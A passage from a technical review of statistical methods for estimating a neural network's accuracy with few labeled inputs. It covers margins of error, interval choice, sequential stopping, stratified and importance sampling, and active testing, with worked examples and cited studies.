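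The tester has to guess A to use the formula, and a cautious guess is a low one. A one-point margin takes 3,458 labels at 90% accuracy, 6,147 at 80%, and 9,604 in the worst case of 50%. A tester who wants a guarantee that doesn't rely on the bell curve can use Hoeffding's inequality. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) uses it to calculate a labelling budget. For a simple random sample, the inequality requires ln(2/0.05)/(2m²) labels, or 18,445 for a one-point margin. That is about ten times the figure for a 95% accurate network, because the inequality doesn't account for how little correctness varies across such a network's outputs.

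The formula also assumes that the tester draws inputs one at a time. Suppose a tester labels 20 random video clips of ten frames each, and the network tends to get a whole clip right or wrong. In the extreme case, where it always does, the 200 labels give only as much information as 20 independent ones, and the margin is 9.6 points instead of 3.0. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) reports simulations in which the usual correction for such clusters still gave unreliable intervals when the sample was small. Drawing 200 single frames from all the clips avoids the problem.

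### Why the size of the pool hardly matters

The number of inputs in the pool, N, does not appear in the variance formula. It comes in only because a tester never labels the same input twice, which multiplies the variance by (N − n)/(N − 1). If the sample is a small part of the pool, this factor is close to 1. At 95% accuracy, the labels needed are:

| Inputs in the pool | Labels for ±3 points | Labels for ±1 point |
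|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 185 | 955 |
| 10,000 | 199 | 1,544 |
| 100,000 | 203 | 1,793 |
| 1,000,000 | 203 | 1,822 |

Increasing the pool from 100,000 to a million inputs adds only 29 labels to the required sample, so labelling everything is rarely the realistic alternative. At the $0.66 per driving image given earlier, labelling a million images would cost $660,000, while a random sample with a one-point margin costs about $1,200. Simple random sampling therefore already saves 99.8% of the labels on a pool of this size, which is more than a method that needs 99% fewer labels than the whole pool.

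### When failures are rare

A margin of error of one percentage point is little use to someone testing a network that fails on 0.5% of its inputs. A random sample of 200 labeled inputs will contain one failure on average, and has a 37% chance (0.995²⁰⁰) of containing none.

Error rates this low occur in practice. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) describes a proprietary classifier that was wrong on 0.44% of 342,035 cases, although it was built from decision trees and was not a neural network. To estimate that rate to within a tenth of its value, a tester would need about 87,000 random labels, or 69,000 after the correction for pool size. The correction matters here because the sample is about a fifth of the pool.

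Often the tester only has to show that the error rate is below some limit. If the true rate is e, the chance that n random outputs are all correct is (1 − e)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives n ≈ 3/e, which statisticians call the rule of three. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 0.1%, the tester needs about 3,000 correct outputs in a row (exactly 2,995). With 200 correct outputs in a row, the tester can only show that the rate is below about 1.5%.

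Even a network that meets the limit can easily fail this test. If its true error rate is 0.05%, half the limit, it has a 78% chance of at least one failure in 2,995 inputs. Allowing one failure raises the requirement to about 4,740 labels and increases the same network's chance of passing from 22% to 31%. The labels also have to be more accurate than the network. Experts who mislabel 0.1% of inputs would produce about three false failures in 3,000 labels, and experts with the 3% error rate used as an example earlier would produce about 90.

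### Intervals near 100% accuracy

The usual 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus the margin m, calculated using the observed accuracy in place of A. This interval is unreliable when nearly every output is correct. Bowyer and colleagues point out that its width shrinks to zero when every labeled output is correct, even if there are only 20. In their simulations, with true accuracies spread evenly between 0 and 1, nominal 95% intervals from 100 labels contained the true value only 92.5% of the time.

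A larger sample does not reliably fix this. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated how often the usual interval contains a true rate of 0.5%. It does so 94.5% of the time with 591 observations, but only 79.2% with 592. The drop comes from samples with exactly one failure, which make up about 15% of all samples. For these samples, the upper end of the interval falls from 0.5006% to 0.4997%, so the interval no longer includes the true rate.

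Two alternatives avoid the collapse. The Wilson interval contains every accuracy A for which the observed result lies within 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error is computed from A itself and not from the observed share. The exact interval, also called Clopper–Pearson, uses the binomial probabilities directly. For 200 labels they compare as follows:

| Correct outputs | Usual interval | Wilson | Exact |
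|---|---|---|---|
| 190 | 92.0–98.0% | 91.0–97.3% | 91.0–97.6% |
| 198 | 97.6–100.4% | 96.4–99.7% | 96.4–99.9% |
| 200 | 100–100% | 98.1–100% | 98.2–100% |

Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one, because the exact interval is usually wider than necessary. That is good advice for routine reports. But Brown and colleagues note that the Wilson interval's coverage also dips at some proportions very close to 0 and 1, whereas the exact interval's coverage never falls below its stated confidence. The exact interval is therefore the better choice if a contract or a safety case depends on the claim.

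### Subgroups and repeated checks

The precision of each estimate depends on the number of labels used to calculate it. In Plovdiv, 1,419 labeled scans give an estimate of BrainScan's accuracy to within about 1.2 percentage points. Its sensitivity is calculated from only the 201 scans that show strokes, and that estimate has a margin of error of 6.8 points.

According to *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026), a tester needs 99 positive cases to estimate a sensitivity of 90% to within five points at 90% confidence, and 170 if the sensitivity is 80%. If one input in a hundred is positive, a random sample has to contain about 9,900 inputs to yield 99 positives. Precision, the share of the network's alarms that are correct, takes far fewer labels to measure because the tester can see which inputs the network flagged and sample from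 those.

A hospital that wants a three-point margin for each of ten scanners needs about 200 labels per scanner, or 2,000 in all. Comparing two scanners with the same margin takes more labels, because the difference includes the errors of both estimates. With 200 labels per scanner, the margin on the difference is 4.3 points. Small subgroups can also limit the precision of an overall score. Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, studied a benchmark for models that answer questions about images, where the overall score is the plain average of the scores on several datasets. Going from 8,000 examples to all 14,400 narrowed the interval only from 2.9 to 2.7 points, because most of the uncertainty came from the small datasets with the most variable scores.

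The tester also needs a new sample if the distribution has shifted since the last one was labeled. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro assume a new batch at regular intervals for this reason. With 200 labels a month, a fall in accuracy from 95% to 92% has only about a one in four chance of producing a statistically significant difference between two months. A margin of error of one percentage point every month would take about 21,900 labels a year. Repeated checks also produce false alarms. Over 12 months, there is a 46% chance that at least one of the 95% confidence intervals misses the true accuracy.

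### Stopping when the interval looks good

All these calculations assume that the tester fixes n in advance. They don't hold if the tester labels a few inputs at a time and stops once the result looks precise enough. Suppose a tester does this with a network that is 95% accurate, computing the usual interval after every label from the tenth onwards and stopping when the margin is below one percentage point. In 60% of such tests the first ten outputs are all correct, so the margin is zero and the tester stops and reports an accuracy of 100%.

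Wilson or exact intervals would prevent this mistake, but they don't correct for checking the results repeatedly. A 95% interval has a 5% chance of missing the true value at one sample size chosen beforehand, and each further look adds another chance to miss. With five equally spaced looks, at least one interval misses in about 14% of tests, and with 20 looks, in about 25%. A tester who stops at the first favorable result will tend to stop on one of these misses.

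One remedy is to plan the looks in advance and widen every interval to compensate. Arviv and colleagues use a method that Stuart Pocock published in 1977 for clinical trials, which applies the same stricter cutoff at each look. For five looks, the multiplier rises from 1.96 to 2.41. For a model with 95% accuracy, reaching a one-point margin then takes about 2,770 labels instead of 1,825, but the tester may stop earlier if the answer is already clear. When Arviv and colleagues replayed the recorded results of 206 models, estimating every score to within two points took 50% of the examples, and dropping any model clearly below 60 reduced that to 30%. The savings were in computing time, since the benchmark was already labeled, but the same rule works for a tester who pays for each label.

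A confidence sequence allows the tester to look after every label and stop at any point. It is a series of intervals with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement*, construct one for right-or-wrong outcomes drawn from a finite pool:

1. List every possible number of correct outputs in the pool, from 0 to N, and give each the same starting weight.
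2. After each label, update the weights by Bayes' rule, so that numbers that made the result more likely gain weight.
3. Rule out any number whose weight has fallen to a twentieth of its starting value. The numbers that remain form the interval.

For the true number, the starting weight divided by the current weight equals 1 on average at every step. A quantity that behaves like this and can't be negative has at most a 1 in 20 chance of reaching 20, however long the tester continues. The procedure therefore wrongly rules out the true number in at most 5% of tests. Unequal starting weights are also valid if the tester chooses them before seeing any labels and gives every number some weight. A bad choice makes the intervals wider but doesn't change the 5% limit.

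Waudby-Smith and Ramdas illustrate the method with a survey of 1,000 people, 650 of whom prefer one candidate. In a typical simulated run, the pollster could stop after 123 calls. Their *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020) covers scores between 0 and 1, such as the overlap between two outlines. The statistician bets against each possible value of the mean and rules it out once the bets have multiplied the starting money by 20.

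This freedom requires more labels. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, constructed intervals that stay less than twice as wide as ordinary ones over a very large range of sample sizes. The number of labels grows with the square of the precision, so the same margin takes up to four times as many labels, or up to 7,300 for a margin of one percentage point when the network is 95% accurate. A tester who only wants a fixed margin should choose n in advance.

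Confidence sequences are more useful for a yes-or-no decision, such as whether accuracy exceeds 90%. If the true accuracy is 95%, a fixed sample of about 300 labels has a 90% chance of showing this. With equal starting weights and a large pool, the method of Waudby-Smith and Ramdas typically needs about 400 labels at 95% accuracy, but only about 125 at 98%. It therefore saves labels when the network is much more accurate than the tester assumed when setting the fixed sample size.

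A tester who requires 2,995 correct outputs in a row can stop at the first failure without correcting for early stopping, because the network has already failed the test and further labels can't change that.

Sequential testing also leaves open which input to label next. In *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Hsu and Shekhar (2026) used other models' past results to predict which questions would be most informative about a new model, and built confidence sequences around several selection rules based on these predictions. On some of their synthetic datasets, drawing questions uniformly at random narrowed the interval faster than the more elaborate rules. According to their analysis, this happens because the predictions can be wrong and because evidence accumulates more slowly when a rule almost never picks certain questions.

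## Choosing a sample that represents the whole pool

A random sample can misrepresent the pool by chance. Suppose a network has low confidence on 20% of the pool. A random sample of 200 inputs will contain 40 of these on average, but the number will range from about 29 to 51 in 95% of samples. Too many make the network look worse than it is, and too few make it look better. The tester can see the network's confidence on every input before paying for any labels, so they can remove this error by drawing exactly 40 low-confidence inputs and 160 others. Statisticians call this stratified sampling and the groups strata.

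### How grouping reduces the variance

Let group g contain a share w_g of the pool, and let a_g be the network's accuracy in that group. The law of total variance splits the variance of a single random draw into two sums:

A(1 − A) = Σ w_g a_g(1 − a_g) + Σ w_g (a_g − A)²

The first sum is the variation within the groups, and the second comes from the differences between them. Under proportional allocation, each group's share of the labels equals its share of the pool. This removes the second sum from the estimate's variance, because the number of inputs from each group is no longer random.

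Li and colleagues build on this law by looking for a variable that testers can compute without labels and that best explains whether an output is correct. If the variable explained correctness completely, the network would be either always right or always wrong on inputs with the same value, and one label per value would give the exact accuracy. They see the same idea behind coverage in ordinary software testing, where testers try to cover every path through a program because inputs that take the same path tend to all work or all fail.

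Take a pool in which 80% of the inputs are high-confidence with 1% errors, and 20% are low-confidence with 21% errors. The overall error rate is 5%, so A(1 − A) is 0.0475. It splits as follows:

- within the groups: 0.8 × 0.01 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.21 × 0.79 = 0.0411
- between the groups: 0.8 × 0.04² + 0.2 × 0.16² = 0.0064

The variance ratio is a method's variance divided by that of simple random sampling with the same number of labels. For proportional allocation it is 0.0411/0.0475 = 0.87, so the tester needs 13% fewer labels for the same precision. The saving is small because the low-confidence group still contains both right and wrong outputs.

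Proportional allocation is also safe, because the second sum can't be negative, so even a useless grouping does about as well as random sampling. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, confirmed this on collections of chatbot answers that people had already judged. They grouped the answers into ten bins by an automatic judge's scores and used proportional allocation. In eight comparisons, the variance was 0.62 to 0.93 times what it was without the score bins. When they shuffled the scores, the gain disappeared, but the estimates were no worse than without the bins.

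Finer groups are not always better. In one test, dividing each of four kinds of task into ten bins made 40 groups. With a budget of 100 labels, 30 of these groups received only two labels each, and using five bins for each kind of task gave a smaller error.

### Giving the uncertain group more labels

Labels are more useful in groups where correctness varies more. In the example, the standard deviation of correctness, √(a_g(1 − a_g)), is 0.10 in the confident group and 0.41 in the other. Neyman allocation, named after a 1934 paper by Jerzy Neyman, gives each group labels in proportion to its size times its standard deviation. The products are 0.080 and 0.081, so the groups get 99 and 101 of the 200 labels.

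The sample now contains far too many low-confidence inputs, so its plain average would be wrong. The tester instead calculates the accuracy in each group and weights it by the group's share of the pool, here 0.8 and 0.2. With n_g labels in group g, the variance of this estimate is

Variance = Σ w_g² a_g(1 − a_g)/n_g

The variance ratio falls to 0.55. A one-point margin then takes about 1,000 labels instead of 1,825.

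This calculation uses the error rates in the two groups, which the tester doesn't know. Suppose the network's confidence doesn't predict its errors, so both groups have a 5% error rate. The table shows the variance ratio for four ways of dividing the labels, first if the assumed error rates are right and then if both are 5%.

| Share of labels for the confident group | Errors of 1% and 21% | Errors of 5% in both |
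|---|---|---|
| 80% (proportional) | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| 65% | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| 49% (Neyman) | 0.55 | 1.37 |
| 20% | 0.84 | 3.25 |

If the network's confidence doesn't help predict its errors, a tester using the Neyman quotas needs 37% more labels than with a random sample for the same precision. The estimate is less precise but still unbiased, because every input within a group has the same chance of selection and the weights correct for the quotas. A compromise of 65% gets most of the benefit at much less risk. Even when confidence is informative, going beyond the Neyman quotas and taking even more labels from the less confident group is a bad idea, because the confident group makes up most of the pool and a handful of labels can't measure it well.

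The best quotas also change if labels in one group cost more. Morikawa, Pervin and Kim (2026) note in *TS-Neyman* that the tester should divide each group's quota by the square root of its cost per label. If a low-confidence input takes 1.4 times as long to label, the confident group's share rises from 49% to 54%.

### Confidence groups when the network fits badly

Li and colleagues tried this with groups based on confidence. Using settings chosen in pilot experiments, they split the pool into the most confident 80%, the next 10% and the least confident 10%, and gave these groups 20%, 40% and 40% of the labels. They tested the method on small networks that classify handwritten digits, using the 10,000 test images in the MNIST dataset.

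On three networks with accuracies of 93% to 99%, the variance ratios were 0.38, 0.37 and 0.20. The team then trained three more networks, each on data with the labels of two digits swapped throughout (eight and zero, seven and one, and nine and three). These networks were 77% to 80% accurate on the test images, and the variance ratios rose to 3.3, 3.8 and 2.9. A tester using the method on them would need about three times as many labels as with plain random sampling.

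The quotas explain most of this. A network that has learned to call every eight a zero does so with full confidence, so its errors are spread over all three groups. If the error rate were the same in each, the variance ratio would be

0.8²/0.2 + 0.1²/0.4 + 0.1²/0.4 = 3.25

which is close to the reported figures. With proportional allocation, the same uninformative groups would have given a ratio of about 1. The harm came from trusting confidence enough to give 80% of the pool only 20% of the labels.

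The results on the corrupted networks matter more to a tester than the results on the good networks, because people test when they suspect a poor fit. When a network suits the data, grouping inputs by confidence only saves labels on a test that would have turned out well anyway. The tester also has to set the quotas before seeing any labels, and so before knowing whether the network suits the data.

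Chen, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Practical Accuracy Estimation for Efficient Deep Neural Network Testing*, found the same failure in networks that nobody had tampered with. They used Li and colleagues' code to rerun the method on VGG-19, an image classifier that was right on 65% of the ImageNet test pictures. With 100 labels, the typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) was 8.5 percentage points, against 4.3 for random sampling, a variance ratio of almost 4. Confidence may still have been useful here. VGG-19 was wrong on about a third of the pictures, so it probably made many mistakes in its most confident 80% too, and 20 labels from that group are too few to measure them. Even on a digit reader with 95% accuracy, sampling by confidence group did no better than random sampling with 50 labels and did worse with 100.

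Liu and colleagues also observed the problem in current systems. They tested 19 programs that answer questions and cite evidence, to estimate how often the evidence supports the answer. Each program had answered 1,000 questions, and the budget was 250 labels. An automatic judge scored every answer, and the team compared proportional quotas with quotas calculated from the spread estimated from the scores. The calculated quotas improved the estimate for 13 of the 19 programs, but the effect ranged from a 49.5% reduction in mean squared error to a 71.7% increase.

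In the worst case, the highest-scoring answers looked nearly certain to the judge, so the rule cut their quota from 25 labels to five. People found that the evidence supported only 77% of those answers. In the best case, the five lowest-scoring groups really were uniform, and the rule moved labels from them to groups where the answers varied.

Making the judge's probabilities less extreme before calculating the quotas reduced the error in 20 of 27 comparisons, and making them more extreme increased it in 26. This fits the table above, where quotas closer to proportional lose little accuracy and protect against overconfidence. Liu and colleagues recommend starting with proportional quotas, which is sound advice when testing a network on unfamiliar data.

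### Learning the quotas from the first labels

A tester could instead label a pilot sample from each group, estimate the spreads and then set the quotas. This works badly if the pilot is small. In a group with 1% errors, ten pilot labels have a 90% chance of showing no errors. The estimated spread is then zero, and the Neyman formula gives the group no further labels. *Adaptive multi-wave sampling for efficient chart validation* (2025) also warns of unstable early estimates and quotas that drop to zero.

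Morikawa and colleagues tested ways of setting quotas on a large collection of online comments, which they divided into five groups by a text classifier's confidence. The error rate fell from 31% in the least confident group to 2% in the most confident. They compared each method with ideal Neyman quotas, which they could calculate because they had all the labels. Equal quotas, which are nearly proportional here because the groups are about the same size, gave 1.0 to 1.2 times the squared error of the ideal quotas. Quotas from a small pilot gave 1.3 times the ideal error with 100 labels and 15.7 times with 2,000. The ratio grew because a group that had misleadingly looked uniform in the pilot stayed almost unsampled even as the number of labels increased.

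The paper's own method, TS-Neyman, chooses one input at a time. For each group, it randomly draws a spread that is plausible given the labels so far, then picks the group where one more label would reduce the variance most if those spreads were correct. A group with few labels has a wide range of plausible spreads, so the method keeps sampling from it. Its error stayed within about 8% of the ideal, but equal quotas were at most 21% above the ideal, so the method had little room to improve on them. It also requires experts who can deliver labels one by one.

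### Matching the network's internal values

After grouping by confidence failed, Li and colleagues grouped by the values in the last hidden layer, the final set of neurons before the output, in a method called cross-entropy sampling. Developers often adapt a network to a new task by retraining only the part after this layer, which suggests that the layer's values stay useful when the data change. Li and colleagues also tried surprise in place of confidence, but it was ineffective.

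Ordinary groups are impossible here because there are too many combinations of neuron values. If the tester divides the range of each neuron into 20 sections, ten neurons alone have about ten trillion combinations, and nearly all of them contain no input. The team therefore treats the neurons as independent and tries to match the distribution of each one separately:

1. Divide each neuron's range into 20 equal sections and count what share of the pool falls into each.
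2. Draw 30 inputs at random to start the sample.
3. Draw 300 random sets of five further inputs, and calculate for each set how well the enlarged sample would match the pool.
4. Add the best set and repeat from step 3 until the labelling budget is used up.
5. Have the selected inputs labeled and take the plain average of correct outputs.

The cross-entropy, −Σ P(z) log Q(z), averaged over the neurons, measures the mismatch between the sample and the pool. P(z) is the share of the pool in section z, and Q(z) is the share of the sample. The cross-entropy is smallest when the two sets of shares match exactly. Suppose a neuron has only two occupied sections, with 80% and 20% of the pool. A sample with the same shares has a cross-entropy of 0.500, one with 90% and 10% has 0.545, and an even split has 0.693.

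Like surprise-based selection, the method needs the network's internal values, but it doesn't need the training data. Choosing 100 inputs took eight seconds for a digit-recognition network and seven minutes for VGG-19.

The team ran 20 experiments, most with sample sizes from 35 to 180 and 50 repetitions at each size. The 16 main experiments covered the six digit readers, large ImageNet classifiers, and networks that steer a car from camera images. Some of the steering images had blocked patches or altered lighting, and some of the ImageNet pictures had reduced resolution. The variance ratios ranged from 0.38 to 0.71. For the three digit readers with corrupted training, where confidence groups had failed, the ratios were 0.50, 0.38 and 0.48. The smallest gain, a ratio of 0.71, came with the most accurate network. In the other four experiments, the pools had only 100 or 300 inputs, and the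 average ratios ranged from 0.38 to 0.59.

If these figures held generally, a tester could halve the labelling cost without trusting the network's confidence, but Chen and colleagues did not find such a saving. Averaged over their 24 combinations of network and test set, the typical error with 50 labels was 4.4 points for cross-entropy sampling and 4.8 for random sampling. With 180 labels, random sampling was slightly better, at 2.4 points compared with 2.6.

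### Clusters and typical examples

Chen and colleagues proposed PACE, which chooses inputs without randomness. It also starts from the last hidden layer by default. A clustering algorithm groups inputs that lie close together and leaves isolated ones unclustered. PACE gives 80% of the labels to the clusters, in proportion to their size. Within each cluster, it selects the inputs that together best resemble the whole cluster. The other 20% of the labels go to the isolated inputs, from which PACE repeatedly picks the one farthest from those already chosen.

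With 50 to 180 labels, the average error of PACE was between 1.2 and 2.3 percentage points, about half that of random sampling. It had the smallest error in 295 of 336 comparisons. Part of this lead comes from how the team measured error. They ran PACE once for each setting and recorded the size of its error, but ran the random methods 50 times and took the root of the mean squared error, which gives extra weight to large errors. For a bell-shaped distribution, the average size of an error is 80% of the root mean squared error, so a single random sample scored the same way as PACE would appear to beat random sampling by 20% on average and have the smaller error in about 68% of comparisons. PACE exceeds both figures, but its advantage in typical error is closer to 40% than to the reported 51%.

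PACE's error also varies erratically with the number of labels. On one CIFAR-10 network, it was 2.7 points with 50 labels, 0.1 with 70 and 2.3 with 110. Chen and colleagues attribute such jumps to imperfect clusters and to rounding when they divide the labels among the clusters. A tester with a single PACE estimate can't tell whether it is accurate.

Reserving a fixed 20% of the sample for isolated inputs can also distort a plain average. Suppose these inputs make up 5% of the pool, and the network is wrong on 25% of them and 5% of the rest. The true error rate is 6%, but a sample with 20% isolated inputs will give an estimate of 9% on average. Weighting each group's error rate by its share of the pool would correct this.

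### Is a matched sample unbiased?

Li and colleagues argue that cross-entropy sampling is unbiased because the overall accuracy equals the average of the group accuracies, weighted by group size. But a plain average of the sample is unbiased only if the sample contains the right share of every combination of neuron values and the inputs within each combination are drawn fairly. The procedure guarantees neither condition, because it matches one neuron at a time, only approximately, and selects whichever inputs improve the match.

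A pool of three inputs shows how this can go wrong. Two inputs fall into one section of a neuron's range, the third falls into another, and the budget is two labels. The sample that best matches the pool takes one input from each section, so it always includes the third input and includes each of the others half the time. If the network is wrong only on the third, the sample always shows 50% accuracy, while the true figure is 67%. In a stratified sample, weighting the sections by two thirds and one third would correct the estimate. Such weights aren't available when there are trillions of combinations and most are missing from the sample.

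The evidence conflicts on whether the bias is large in practice. Going from 50 to 180 labels should cut the typical error of an unbiased estimate almost in half. In Chen and colleagues' results for a network that reads house numbers, the error of random sampling fell from 4.6 to 2.0 points over that range, but the error of cross-entropy sampling fell only from 5.8 to 4.7. A constant bias of about four points would produce this pattern. Cross-entropy sampling's error also fell only slightly, from 5.2 to 4.4, for the digit reader that had learned to swap sevens and ones, although Li and colleagues had reported one of their best variance ratios for the same kind of network. However, Li and colleagues mention another experiment in which the advantage over random sampling remained stable up to 2,500 labels, which a large bias would have prevented. Both teams used the same published code, and neither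 explains the difference.

Selection requires no labels, so a tester could run the selection procedure thousands of times and count how often it picks each input. A plain average is only certain to be unbiased if every input has the same chance of selection, so large differences in these counts would be a reason to suspect bias.

The possible bias also prevents a valid confidence interval. For the house-number network, the usual formula for 180 random labels gives a margin of 4.8 points. The typical error of cross-entropy sampling was about that large, so an interval with that margin would often have missed the true accuracy. Repeating the selection several times with separate labels would show how much the estimates vary, but not whether they share a bias. With PACE, repetition can't show even the variation, because every run on the same pool selects the same inputs. *DeepSample* (2024),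 which compares ways of sampling inputs to estimate a network's accuracy, raises a related objection that PACE is not based on probabilistic sampling and guarantees neither an unbiased estimate nor convergence to the true accuracy.

Stratified sampling with quotas fixed in advance does allow an interval. The tester puts the observed accuracy of each group into the variance formula, so the interval widens if the confidence scores turn out to be misleading. It can still be too narrow when no errors are found in a group. In the example with Neyman quotas, there is a 37% chance that the network is correct on all 99 labeled inputs from the confident group. The formula then treats that group as perfect, and the margin shrinks from about 2.2 points to 1.6. The tester can avoid this mistake by calculating an exact interval for each group, at 97.5% confidence so that both hold together with 95% confidence,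 but the result is wider.

Setting quotas from earlier labels causes another problem, because the same labels then affect both where to sample and the estimate itself. When Liu and colleagues set quotas from a pilot and reused the pilot labels in the estimate, their nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time.

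## Sampling likely errors more often and correcting for it

Stratified sampling gives every input in a group the same chance of selection. A tester can also give each input its own chance, so that an input with an output confidence of 55% is more likely to be selected than one with 90%. The sample then contains a larger share of failures than the operational data, and the tester has to weight each result to correct for this. Statisticians call this unequal-probability sampling, or importance sampling when they use it in simulations.

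### Why the weights remove the bias

Let yᵢ be 1 if the network fails on input i and 0 if its output is correct. The average of yᵢ over the pool is the error rate, e = 1 − A. The tester gives each of the N inputs a probability qᵢ, with the probabilities adding up to 1, and draws one input with these probabilities. The tester then labels it and records yᵢ/(N qᵢ). With equal probabilities, N qᵢ is 1 and the recorded value is yᵢ. A failure counts half if the input was twice as likely to be drawn as under uniform sampling, and double if it was half as likely.

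To find the average recorded value over many draws, multiply each possible value by its probability and add them up:

Σ qᵢ · yᵢ/(N qᵢ) = (1/N) Σ yᵢ = e

The selection probabilities cancel, so the estimate is unbiased even if the tester chose them badly, as long as every failure could be selected. Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz published this estimator in 1943 for surveys, where a statistician might sample farms with probability proportional to acreage because large farms contribute most to the total harvest.

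The probabilities do affect the variance, which is lowest when they are proportional to the loss. The loss measures how bad an output is. Here it is yᵢ, but for a network that steers a car it could be the squared error of the steering angle. If qᵢ is input i's share of the total loss in the pool, every draw gives the same value, (1/N) Σ yᵢ, so a single label is enough to compute the exact error rate. Nobody can do this in practice, because it requires knowing every loss in advance.

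With only a warning score to go on, the best rule is different. Suppose the score tells the tester that inputs like i fail with probability pᵢ. With n draws from a large pool, the variance is

Variance = (1/n) [(1/N) Σ pᵢ/(N qᵢ) − e²]

The variance is smallest when qᵢ is proportional to the square root of pᵢ. Drawing inputs in proportion to pᵢ itself gives a variance of e(1 − e)/n, the same as simple random sampling, because N qᵢ then equals pᵢ/e and every term in the sum equals e.

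The pool used earlier, in which 80% of the inputs have 1% errors and 20% have 21%, shows the difference. With 200 labels, the three rules give:

| Chance of selection | Failures found | Variance ratio | Effect of one confident failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all inputs | 10 | 1.00 | 0.5 points |
| Proportional to √pᵢ | 23 | 0.57 | 0.9 points |
| Proportional to pᵢ | 36 | 1.00 | 2.5 points |

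Sampling in proportion to pᵢ finds the most failures, but the few failures from the confident group get such large weights that the estimate is no more precise than one from a random sample. Sampling in proportion to the square root of pᵢ is nearly as precise as using the best quotas for the two groups, which gave a variance ratio of 0.55.

### How one confident failure can upset the estimate

Suppose the tester samples an input at a tenth of the uniform rate because the network is confident about it, and the network turns out to be wrong. The input's weight is 10, so in a sample of 200 it adds 10/200, or 5 percentage points, to the estimated error rate. At a hundredth of the uniform rate, it would add 50 points.

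If such failures make up 1% of the pool, 82% of samples contain none of them, and the estimates from those samples are one point too low on average. Another 16% contain exactly one, which makes the estimate about four points too high. These errors balance out over many samples, but the tester draws only one sample. An interval calculated from that sample doesn't help much either, because a sample without confident failures contains no evidence that they exist.

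The risk is greatest when the chance of selection can fall close to zero. In 2010, Sawade, Landwehr and colleagues, in *Active Risk Estimation*, derived probabilities that avoid this. They considered how to test a model when the training data are unavailable or unlike the data of interest, which is also the position of a hospital with a purchased network. Their rule makes qᵢ proportional to the square root of the expected squared difference between the input's loss and the overall error rate. For right-or-wrong outcomes this is

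qᵢ ∝ √(pᵢ(1 − e)² + (1 − pᵢ)e²)

With an overall error rate of 5%, an input that the model seems certain to get right has a value of 0.05, and one with an even chance of failure has a value of 0.67. The tester still draws the first input about a thirteenth as often as the second. But Sawade and colleagues estimated both the overall error rate and each input's chance of failure from the tested model's own probabilities, so an overconfident model can distort the sampling.

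A tester can also set a minimum probability. Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, never let an input's chance fall below a fifth of the uniform rate. The largest weight is then about 5, so one failure in a sample of 200 can add at most 2.5 percentage points to the estimated failure rate. The tester can also guarantee a minimum by picking an input uniformly at random in, say, one draw out of five. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, point out that this works even with a rule that always picks the most suspicious input, which on its own would give most inputs no chance.

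They also calculated that if the tester never draws certain inputs, the estimated error rate is biased downward by the number of failures among those inputs divided by N. If a tester excludes the most confident 60% of the pool and 1% of those outputs are wrong, the estimate is 0.6 percentage points too low on average, and no weighting of the other inputs can reveal this bias.

### Sampling without replacement

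The simple weights assume that the tester returns each input to the pool after drawing it. A tester who pays for labels would rather remove it, but then the weights are wrong. For example, a pool contains two inputs, one of which is a failure, and the tester labels both in random order. Each input has a 1/2 chance of being drawn first, so a failure drawn first counts fully. The remaining input is certain to be drawn second, so a failure drawn second counts half. The estimate is the average of the two recorded values, which is 50% if the failure comes first and 25% if it comes second. On average the estimate is 37.5%, although the true error rate is 50%.

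The error arises because the second draw only provides information about the inputs still in the pool. Farquhar and colleagues correct this by adding the failures already found. Draw m then gives

aₘ = (1/N)(failures found before draw m) + yₘ/(N qₘ)

Each aₘ is an unbiased estimate, and so is their average, called the plain estimator. In the pool of two, the plain estimator gives 75% or 25%, depending on the order of labeling. It is right on average but wrong in either order, even though the tester has labeled everything.

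Their levelled unbiased risk estimator, or LURE, solves this by combining the draws so that early ones no longer count more than late ones. It estimates the error rate as (1/n) Σ vₘ yₘ, with the weights

vₘ = 1 + (N − n)/(N − m) · (1/((N − m + 1) qₘ) − 1)

Before draw m, N − m + 1 inputs remain. The fraction 1/((N − m + 1) qₘ) is therefore the rate under uniform sampling divided by the rate at which the tester drew the input. If the two rates are equal, the weight is 1. The factor (N − n)/(N − m) moves the weights closer to 1 when the sample makes up a large part of the pool. If the tester labels the whole pool, all the weights are 1 and the estimate is exact.

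If a tester samples 200 inputs from a pool of 1,000 and the first one drawn is a failure that had a tenth of the uniform probability of being selected, LURE gives it a weight of 8.2 instead of 10. With a pool of 100,000, the weight is 9.98, so LURE matters mainly when the pool is small. The formula remains valid if the tester changes the probabilities after each label, so earlier labels can be used to improve later selections.

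### Active testing

Kossen and colleagues use this freedom in a method called active testing. A second model, the surrogate, estimates how likely the tested network is to be wrong on each input. When the tester is measuring accuracy, this likelihood is 1 minus the surrogate's probability for the class that the network predicted. The tester draws an input with probability proportional to this likelihood, has it labeled, may retrain the surrogate on the new label, and repeats. At the end, the tester uses LURE to estimate the network's performance.

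In the main experiments, the team tested image classifiers on pools of 1,000 pictures. The surrogates were groups of five or ten other networks of the same design, trained once on the original training data. Active testing needed about a quarter as many labels as random sampling on CIFAR-10 and on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures, and about half as many on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Most of these results are for the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct class. The saving was similar for accuracy, which the team tested on CIFAR-10.

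Kossen and colleagues compared the median squared error over 1,000 runs, so these savings are not variance ratios. Large weights can make a few runs go badly wrong, which hardly changes a median. The savings when estimating accuracy are also larger than drawing inputs in proportion to their expected loss would suggest. The minimum probability may have helped, and so may the small pools, where LURE benefits more from removing inputs after labelling.

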